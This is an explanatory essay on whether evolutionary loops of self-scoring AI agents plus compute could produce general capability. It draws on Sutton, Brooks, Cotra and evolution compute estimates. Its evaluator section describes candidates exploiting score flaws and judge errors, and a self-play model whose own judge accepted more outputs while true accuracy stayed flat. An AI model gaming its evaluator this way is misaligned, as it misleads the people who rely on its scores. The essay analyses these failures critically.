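# Can evolutionary algorithms and self-scoring agents produce general capabilities quickly, and how much does compute matter?

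## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them, scores them and builds the next round from the ones it selects. Engineers use these algorithms on problems they have no exact method for solving. Researchers have hoped to produce intelligence this way for almost as long as the method has existed. In 1960, the researcher Lawrence Fogel was simulating evolution as a learning process, with the goal of creating artificial intelligence.

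The current version of that hope uses a population of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps. The agents also produce the score, which is called self-scoring. They play each other, judge answers, or set tasks and check the results, so nobody has to label anything by hand. If this works, general AI could come from a simple loop and a lot of compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

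The startup Recursive, which announced $650 million in funding in May 2026, makes a similar claim. It described self-improving AI, driven by "open-ended algorithms", as the fastest path to superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Open-ended learning is training meant to keep producing new tasks and skills instead of converging on one goal. GV, one of the lead investors, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the system is meant to write its own benchmarks, so it would score itself. Recursive had published no technical results when it announced the funding.

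The claim is really four claims:

1. The loop needs no new idea. Programmers already know how to vary, score and select, and they only have to keep doing it.
2. Agents can supply the score.
3. Generality follows if the loop runs long enough.
4. Compute sets the speed, a view whose best-known ancestor is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Sakana AI, a Japanese company with a laboratory for self-improving systems, favors evolutionary loops but opposes "brute-force scaling", noting that human cognition evolved under tight constraints. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, puts more weight on compute. In NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, he expects processing power to become the main resource for attacking humanity's problems once the loop works. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* disputes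 the loop itself, arguing that the engineers who write the learning code have taken over evolution's job and do it by design rather than blind search.

Everyone in this dispute can accept that enough compute would produce general capabilities. *JaxLife* (2024), a paper on simulated evolution, argues that in principle a full-fidelity physics simulation of Earth, run for billions of years, could produce beings as capable as humans. The disagreement is about how much less compute would suffice. In his 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AI projects with 2020's ideas and a trillion times more compute, about $10^{35}$ FLOP for the largest projects. He gives a 90% chance that they would produce an AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within five years. One of his routes is an evolutionary loop that runs 50,000 variants of an elaborate language-model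 agent, copies the ones that did best, and repeats for 50,000 generations. He calls the argument subjective and hand-wavy, and the 90% is a judgment about an imagined world, but it gives an estimate of how much compute might be enough.

### One generation, step by step

Take a rucksack that holds 10 kilograms and five items, A to E. They weigh 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 kilograms, and they are worth 10, 7, 6, 3 and 1 points. A candidate is a string of five digits, with a 1 for each item that goes in and a 0 for each that stays out. Its score is the total worth of the load, or zero if the load is too heavy. The search starts from four random strings:

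| Candidate | Items packed | Weight (kg) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01001 | B, E | 5 | 8 |
| 10001 | A, E | 6 | 11 |
| 00110 | C, D | 5 | 9 |
| 11100 | A, B, C | 12 | 0 |

Selection keeps the two best strings, 10001 and 00110, as parents. Recombination cuts both after the third digit and swaps the tails, which makes 10010 and 00101. Mutation flips a random digit, say the second digit of 00101, which becomes 01101. Parents and children together form the next generation, which is scored again. The children score 13 and 14, raising the best score from 11 to 14 in one round. Another mutation could flip the third digit of 10010, giving 10110, which would score 19, the most this rucksack allows.

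With only 32 possible strings, a programmer would try them all. The loop is useful when there are too many candidates to list, and it runs the same way on computer programs, game strategies or written instructions. Its steps contain nothing about rucksacks, because all the knowledge of the problem is in the encoding and the score, which a person wrote.

In recent systems, a language model usually generates the variations. It reads the selected parents and writes a new candidate, while ordinary code outside the model scores candidates and updates the population, as *PathWise* (2026) describes. The model's changes draw on what it learned in training, unlike random mutations. That training is part of the search's inherited knowledge, which means everything the search starts with, including a pretrained model, a hand-built simulator or expert hints in a prompt. Some systems also evolve the instructions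 for making mutations, as Promptbreeder does, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Even so, *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) finds that people still design the surrounding loop in program-evolving systems of this kind. So the bare loop contains "no new idea", but it is less obvious that this is true of any loop that works.

### Where the score comes from

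Whatever assigns the score is the evaluator, and evaluators differ in how far they depend on the agent under evaluation.

A fixed test, such as the rucksack score or a suite of checks that a program must pass, depends on it least. But a fixed test can still be a bad one. A candidate that earns a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure is a score exploit, and selection will keep it as readily as a candidate that does the task.

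A simulator also has fixed rules, but a candidate's behaviour determines which parts of the simulated world come into play, including any part where the physics is wrong. Kokotajlo's essay describes antennas produced by this type of search, which repeatedly generates, simulates and tweaks designs. They flew on a NASA spacecraft and performed much better than the contractor's designs. This is a good example because the flight tested the antennas outside the simulator used to select them.

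When agents compete, their scores depend on their opponents. If all the agents improve together, the average win rate stays at one half. They can also go round in circles, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. Import AI (2026) reports on DRQ, a system that evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight over a simulated computer's memory. DRQ prevents circling by having new programs play the champions of all previous rounds. To check whether the programs had improved, the researchers also ran them against human-written programs they had not faced before. The evolved programs became more robust over many rounds. Although the agents determine how difficult the contest is, the rules of the game decide who wins.

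A trained judge is a model that has learned from human ratings or past results to predict how good an answer is, and its prediction serves as the score. It can score things no test covers, such as an essay, but selection will favour answers that exploit its mistakes to get a higher score than they deserve.

Dependence is greatest when one language model both writes and grades the candidates. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes the selection signal in this case as mostly self-referential. *CARE* (2026) warns that biases shared by the generator and evaluator can reinforce existing errors, and ranks formal proofs and the results of running code as more direct evidence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a self-play experiment, in which a model is trained against copies or earlier versions of itself. The model's own judge accepted more and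 more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden reference answers stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted the same false positives, so using a different model as the judge does not guarantee reliable grading either.

Self-scoring seems safest where rules or running code can check the result. Many tasks that a general system should handle have no such check, which makes the claim harder to support.

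Noise makes trouble even for a sound evaluator. Chen and colleagues work out what happens in a loop where nothing improves at all. The loop scores a starting system and then $N$ proposals, each exactly as good as the start, with independent random error in every score, and it accepts any proposal that beats the current best. The $i$-th score is a new record with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted "improvements" is

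$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}.$$

For 99 proposals that is 4.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported gain averages about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, even though the true gain is zero. Real loops have correlated errors and needn't match these figures. Still, a rising score inside the loop is weak evidence of a true gain until somebody tests the result on tasks not used in the selection.

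### General capability and narrow records

General capability means competence that carries over to tasks the system was neither trained nor selected on. A narrow record is a very good result on the task the system was scored on. The two are easy to confuse because "unseen" can describe very different tasks. For a packing program, an unseen task could be a new rucksack, a new kind of packing problem, or tax law, and people would regard only success on the last as general.

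The Core War result is near the bottom of this ladder because the opponents were unseen but the game was the same. Chen and colleagues call it a scope gap when a study's claim is about open-ended domains but its experiments use benchmarks that code can check. The numbers in such a study may be sound, but they support only a smaller claim.

### What a run costs, and three meanings of "quickly"

The compute for an evolutionary search follows from an identity:

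$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{population} \times \text{generations} \times \text{FLOP per evaluation}$$

The last factor has to include the compute used to produce each candidate as well as to test it. A population of 1,000 over 1,000 generations means a million evaluations. If each takes $10^{15}$ FLOP, the total is $10^{21}$ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so one chip could in theory finish in about twelve days.

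Now suppose each evaluation requires training a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, the upper end of the size range for most large downloadable models in Epoch AI's data. The total becomes $10^{30}$ FLOP. The largest training run with a published Epoch AI estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quoted that figure in September 2025, when it was already the record. Developers often keep such numbers secret, so larger runs may exist. The search would use about 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's training run. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, individual training runs would take nearly five years to grow 2,000-fold.

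Both cases use the same loop, but the compute they need differs by a factor of a billion. Kokotajlo's essay contains a still larger example, which simulates 100,000 brains for a year in each of 100,000 generations. At $10^{25}$ FLOP per brain, the total is $10^{35}$ FLOP. Better ideas can reduce the total, since a more efficient test lowers the compute per candidate and better-aimed variation lowers the number of candidates and generations.

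"Quickly" can mean in few generations, with little compute or in little calendar time, and a method can be quick in one sense but not in the others. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets a language-model agent run its own experiments on a program between official evaluations. On two design tasks, it matched the final quality of rival methods with far fewer evaluations, but at comparable cost.

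Calendar time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Candidates within a generation can be trained at the same time, but each generation needs the scores of the one before. In the high-compute example, a million H100s running at their peak rate, with a thousand assigned to each model, could train all 1,000 models of a generation in twelve days. A thousand generations would then take about 32 years. Using more chips per model would shorten this only as long as training spreads efficiently over them. Developers of ordinary models also choose between more chips and longer runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

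### Questions to put to each case

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort self-improving systems by what they update, what feedback they use, what they inherit and what control stays outside. To test a claim about speed and generality, compute and transfer need entries of their own:

1. What varies: digits, network weights, programs, prompts, or the improvement procedure itself?
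2. What scores it, and how far does that evaluator depend on the agent?
3. What did the search inherit?
4. How much compute and how much calendar time did it take?
5. What came out?
6. How far does the result transfer beyond the tasks that selected it?
7. What happened when only the compute changed, or only the method?

The last of these separates the effect of compute from that of ideas, and it requires a controlled comparison. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) compares methods of evolving coding agents while holding the models, starting agents and schedules equal, and its own method produces stronger agents at a lower cost of running the models. Researchers can express such a difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Another useful control is independent sampling. It draws many separate answers from a model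 and keeps the best, with no selection between rounds, so evolution has added nothing if sampling does as well on the same budget.

Few studies use controls this strict. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty percent tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22% checked the outcome of two or more reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, but only four of those compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget.

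## The argument that ideas are cheap compared with computing power

The best-known case for compute over ideas comes from the history of AI, not from controlled comparisons. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. His essay fills about two pages, and the argument has three premises:

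1. Compute keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, and in that case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available.
2. Search and learning can absorb the extra compute. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of moves. Learning means adjusting a system in response to data or experience.
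3. Hand-built knowledge helps at first and then holds a system back. It takes up researchers' time, they grow attached to it, and it complicates their methods in ways that make them harder to scale.

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, which Sutton considers irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search effectively at scale. Self-play also mattered in Go because it let programs learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

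In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that infer the most likely words from a sound signal. These models needed much more computation. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed features. Neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced these programs.

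Sutton advises building in only "meta-methods" that can discover things, and leaving the discoveries to the agent. The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed letting a search produce the learning algorithms too. An evolutionary loop is a search method, so on Sutton's account it should keep improving as it gets more compute. But Sutton doesn't say how fast, and his examples are all systems for a single kind of task. They are evidence that relying on compute works best for chess or speech recognition, which is a narrower claim than saying it produces general capability.

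### Three meanings of "cheap"

Sutton never writes that ideas are cheap. People who draw that conclusion from his essay could mean any of three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas are easy to find | Several groups find the same idea independently, soon after they have the compute to use it | Developers spend heavily on experiments before they find something that works |
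| Ideas are easy to copy | Followers catch up quickly and need fewer experiments | One developer stays ahead of others that have equal compute |
| Ideas have a small effect at fixed compute | Old methods nearly match new ones on the same budget | New methods bring large compute-equivalent gains |

An idea can be easy to discover and copy but still save a great deal of computation. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) means examining $35^{10}$ positions, or about $3 \times 10^{15}$. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. In the best case, it cuts the number to about $2 \times 35^5$, or 100 million, so at this depth it can be worth as much as a 26-million-fold increase in compute. Several researchers came up with it independently in the early decades of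 computer chess, and any programmer can copy it from a textbook. Even the "brute force" search in Sutton's first example depended on this idea.

The claim that a simple loop needs only compute depends most on ideas being easy to find. Even if the loop needed a powerful idea, it wouldn't be delayed for long unless that idea took decades to find.

Some evidence suggests that copying is easy. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer are so close behind. This lag is an imperfect measure of how fast ideas spread, since followers can also train on the leaders' outputs.

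### Does more compute arrive, and does it pay?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He disputed the first premise by pointing out that Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, was slowing down. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. He also noted that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain runs on 20 watts.

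Compute for AI has kept growing, partly because developers are spending more on it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Sutton's argument assumed falling prices, which help everyone who waits. Growth from bigger budgets helps only the companies that can pay, and it will slow if their budgets grow more slowly. Brooks shared this concern, writing that training already cost more than large university departments could afford.

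The second premise needs extra compute to keep paying off. The evidence for this is the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that these relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are observed regularities and could break down. They usually take the form of a power law,

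$$L = aC^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is the compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to data. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* emphasizes how steep this is, while accepting that scaling has clearly worked and that small reductions in error came with much better text. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, adds that people really use "diminishing returns" to mean results worse than the known power laws predict. A disappointing return on a tenfold increase in compute may be exactly what the law predicted. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. Epoch AI notes that its successor, GPT-5,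 used less training compute, but regards that as an exception.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has a stronger objection. She examined whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker finds the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

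These comparisons are good evidence that methods and data matter a great deal, which counts against the view that ideas have a small effect. They are weaker evidence against scaling. Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text saves less compute than its size suggests. The winning models are also newer, so Sutton could reply that a large model built with the newer methods would do even better, which the comparisons don't test.

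### The human design in the winning systems

Brooks mainly objects to the third premise. He thinks the supposedly knowledge-free systems contain plenty of human knowledge, just in different places. His best example is the convolutional neural network, which was behind deep learning's success at labelling images. Its designers built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture by making the network apply the same filters at every position. Brooks says a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He doesn't give a measurement, but Sutton's own essay lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision networks keep. So they agree that some human design survives but disagree about how important it is.

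Brooks also counts the work of choosing a network's architecture and labelling its training images. He describes a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red, but recognising a surface's colour under changing light is hard to learn from pixels. More labelled images could teach the network to do this, but people would then be supplying the knowledge through the labels. Brooks wants to compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity.

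Search and learning were ideas as well. In *The Wrong Classroom*, Bailey (2019) summarises Brooks as arguing that these methods needed human ingenuity to succeed at all. Sutton partly concedes this when he writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". Finding such a means can take years of research. In a later interview, Sutton described AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a scaled-up version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon, but with an additional innovation in how it searched.

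It is also risky to draw the lesson from history. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. If so, the losing ideas weren't necessarily worse. Specialised chips add to this problem by making it more expensive to try ideas the chips weren't designed for. This argument doesn't make compute less important, though, because when a good idea fails for lack of suitable chips, the chips were the scarce input.

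Sutton's examples are also all successes. A proper test would count the problems where researchers had a general method and plenty of compute and still made no progress. He doesn't count them. He has since called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that needn't hold for the next 70 years.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton is much less keen on large language models than the many people who cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger ones. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "an interesting question" whether they fit his lesson. They use massive computation, but they also contain a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on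 human knowledge and was surpassed.

This makes the lesson hard to test on language models. If they keep improving with compute, that supports the second premise, and if something replaces them, that supports the third. The riskier part of Sutton's forecast is that starting from human text will hold a system back. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this was because researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

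His more recent comments are slightly more favorable to that approach. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, the same steps an evolutionary algorithm uses. He thinks ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step, but he lists AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code as capable of true discovery. Claude Code runs on a language model, so at least one of his examples started from human text.

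Getting new data is a further difficulty. Rogers (2026) points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a program can always get more information about a game by playing another round. With language, people keep supplying the facts. A model can write more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't generate the facts that belong in one. Sutton himself calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* observes that his objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked.

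Sutton doesn't think compute is enough, either. In another 2025 interview, which IBM published in Portuguese as *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, he said that more compute helps but isn't the central ingredient of intelligence. He told Patel that current methods don't make a system generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that worked. In July 2026, he presented an architecture called OaK, in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. He said that nobody can build it yet and that general AI might take five, ten or even twenty years, as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn this way, so he has a commercial interest. Still, he is looking for new ideas, and anyone who cites him to show that AI needs none has to explain that.

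### What it costs to find an idea

Having an idea may cost very little, but testing it on a large model takes compute. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research costs in 2024, for a research and development total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5.

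Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. The rest, about nine dollars for every dollar spent on final runs, paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The rest is therefore an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on compute to test ideas, and nobody outside the company knows how much lower the true figure is.

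The estimate is rough, but its main finding is fairly robust. If the research compute had cost only the reported $1 billion, the final runs' share would rise to 12%. The cost of GPT-4.5 is more uncertain. Epoch estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. These are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments' share of the actual computation is probably smaller, because they tend to leave chips idle more often.

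Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had published their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. If ideas are easier to copy than to find, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, and final runs should take a larger share of their spending. Of the two, only MiniMax fits this prediction, and its figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, without which it falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to establish whether ideas are easier to copy than to find.

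These figures are evidence against the claim that useful ideas are easy to find, at least at the frontier. They also weaken the contrast between ideas and compute, because compute is a large part of the cost of finding an idea. The experiments in an evolutionary loop need compute too. At $2 per chip-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs would buy about $8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, even with every H100 running at its peak rate. A search with a population of 1,000 and 1,000 generations could use at most $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per candidate, which is less than a hundredth of the $10^{24}$ FLOP it takes to train one of the larger downloadable models.

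So a loop that evolves large models would have to try far fewer candidates or test its ideas on small models first. Human researchers do both, but small tests can mislead. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, reanalysed existing data on whether small models' task performance predicts that of larger ones. It found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A loop that selects on small models could therefore discard ideas that would have worked at full size and keep ones that work only in small models.

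## Natural evolution and what it would cost to repeat

Natural evolution is the only known case in which variation and selection produced general intelligence. Genomes varied, and an organism's survival and reproduction served as its score. Nobody designed that score, and it didn't reward intelligence for its own sake. Yet the resulting intelligence is general enough that people can learn tax law and chess, which played no part in their ancestors' survival. The process took about 600 million years from the first neurons, in an environment that nobody had to build. Evolution's value as a precedent depends on whether Earth was typical or lucky, and on how much computation a repeat would take.

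### The existence proof

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument.

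In the version based on problem difficulty, evolution's success shows that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find it by some method. In the version based on evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be able to carry out as much selection as nature did, so running an evolutionary algorithm will give a similar result.

Only the second version supports the claim that a simple loop and enough compute would be enough, but it needs an estimate of how much compute that is. The first version doesn't need this estimate because it relies on engineers' ability to think of clever ideas. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, evidence for that ability has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Both versions also assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce.

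### Why Earth's success proves so little

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in $10^{1000}$ of them. Either way, everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, people can't conclude that evolving intelligence was easy just because it happened here.

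The effect matters for how much compute it would take to repeat evolution. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a thousand, a programmer should expect to simulate about a thousand Earths. If it succeeds on one in $10^{1000}$, no feasible amount of compute would be enough.

Evidence that avoids the effect has to come from things that observers might not have found on their planet. Suppose people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Suppose also that two hypotheses start out equally likely, one that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and the other that it exists on 100% of them. Finding echolocation on Earth then favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. The same reasoning fails for human-level intelligence, because all observers will find it on their planet, however rarely it evolves.

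Shulman and Bostrom look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever after their lineages split from ours, about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Human observers could have existed even if none of these other lineages had become intelligent, so the fact that they did is good evidence that getting from a very simple nervous system to complex learning doesn't take extraordinary luck.

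The survey *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats these animals as unbiased evidence. That goes slightly too far, because the selection effect can still hide luck that all the lineages share. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Octopus brains might also work in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, it may be a hard step up from the level of a crow or an octopus, or the common ancestor's brain may have been a lucky design that was easy to build on.

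The timing of evolution narrows this down further. Suppose intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among planets that succeed within their habitable time $T$, the fraction that finish by an earlier time $t$ is about

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

Earth took about 4.4 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years to produce intelligent life. With seven hard steps, only $0.8^7$, or 21%, of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so that early. Hundreds of hard steps would make Earth's timing almost impossible. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

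Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses that imply more observers like themselves. This favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it, which some philosophers regard as a reason to reject the principle. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", though they accept that the self-sampling assumption leaves room for intelligence to be exceedingly hard to evolve. Cases of convergent evolution are most useful for a search that starts with artificial neural networks, because such a search can skip the origin of neurons, where the evidence is weakest.

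### Counting the computation

The best-known estimate of what evolution cost is in Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's report compares several biological quantities that might indicate how much compute is needed to train such a system. For evolution, it uses three factors:

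- **Time:** about 600 million years since the first neurons, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds.
- **Population:** about $10^{21}$ animals alive at any moment.
- **Computation per animal:** about $10^4$ FLOP per second, based on a nematode, a small worm with around 7,500 synapses.

Their product is

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^4 = 10^{41}\text{ FLOP}.$$

Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, 7 billion human brains add up to $7 \times 10^{24}$, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

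Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead, assuming $10^{25}$ of them throughout a billion years. Simulating them all with a simple model that uses 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP. Their most detailed neuron models would bring the total to about $3 \times 10^{51}$. They report the speed a computer would need to finish in one year, from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP per second. The low end looks like a mistake, since the least compute-intensive model they mention gives $10^{34}$. With that correction, their lowest total is $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, close to Cotra's.

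Cotra's total is $2 \times 10^{14}$ times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of Grok 4's training run. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, closing the gap takes

$$\frac{\log(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log 5} \approx 20.5\text{ years},$$

which means around 2046, counting from Grok 4's release in 2025.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's simulated evolution | $10^{35}$ | $2 \times 10^8$ | 12 |
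| Cotra | $10^{41}$ | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | $3 \times 10^{44}$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ | 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 35 |

Exponential growth makes these huge differences look small, because each factor of ten adds only about 17 months. But the growth can't continue that long with anything like today's chips. Doing $10^{41}$ FLOP in a year would take about 3 billion billion H100s running at their peak rate. At 700 watts each, they would use more than 10,000 times as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth.

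Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later analysis, based on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. The faster growth brings the projected date forward but doesn't change the estimate of how much computation evolution did.

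The evolution estimate of $10^{41}$ is mainly a rough ceiling. Cotra put about 80% on less compute being enough with the methods of 2020, 10% on the evolution estimate, and 10% on needing even more.

### Reasons the total could be wrong

Cotra's total includes the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that this omission could make the total too low by many orders of magnitude. For example, using a million FLOP per second to simulate each worm's surroundings, which isn't much for soil, water and other worms, would multiply the total by a hundred. Cotra also acknowledges that simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

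Shulman and Bostrom agree that copying nature down to its microphysics would be hopeless, but they doubt that anyone would need to. They think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of the ancestral one and need less compute. This is plausible, but somebody would have to design an environment that selects for general intelligence and has no easy score exploits. That would take at least one new idea, and the simple loop was supposed to work without new ideas.

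The total could also be much too high, because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often works against larger ones. Much of selection was for other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. The same lethal mutations kept recurring. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, rather than how many were needed for a search, and animals often survived or died by chance.

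Engineers could avoid much of this waste, but nobody knows how much computation that would save. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting their highest total by 25 orders of magnitude would leave about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than Grok 4's training run, while cutting it by 5 would leave $3 \times 10^{46}$. This range is too wide to show whether evolving intelligence is already feasible or never will be, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough to make it feasible.

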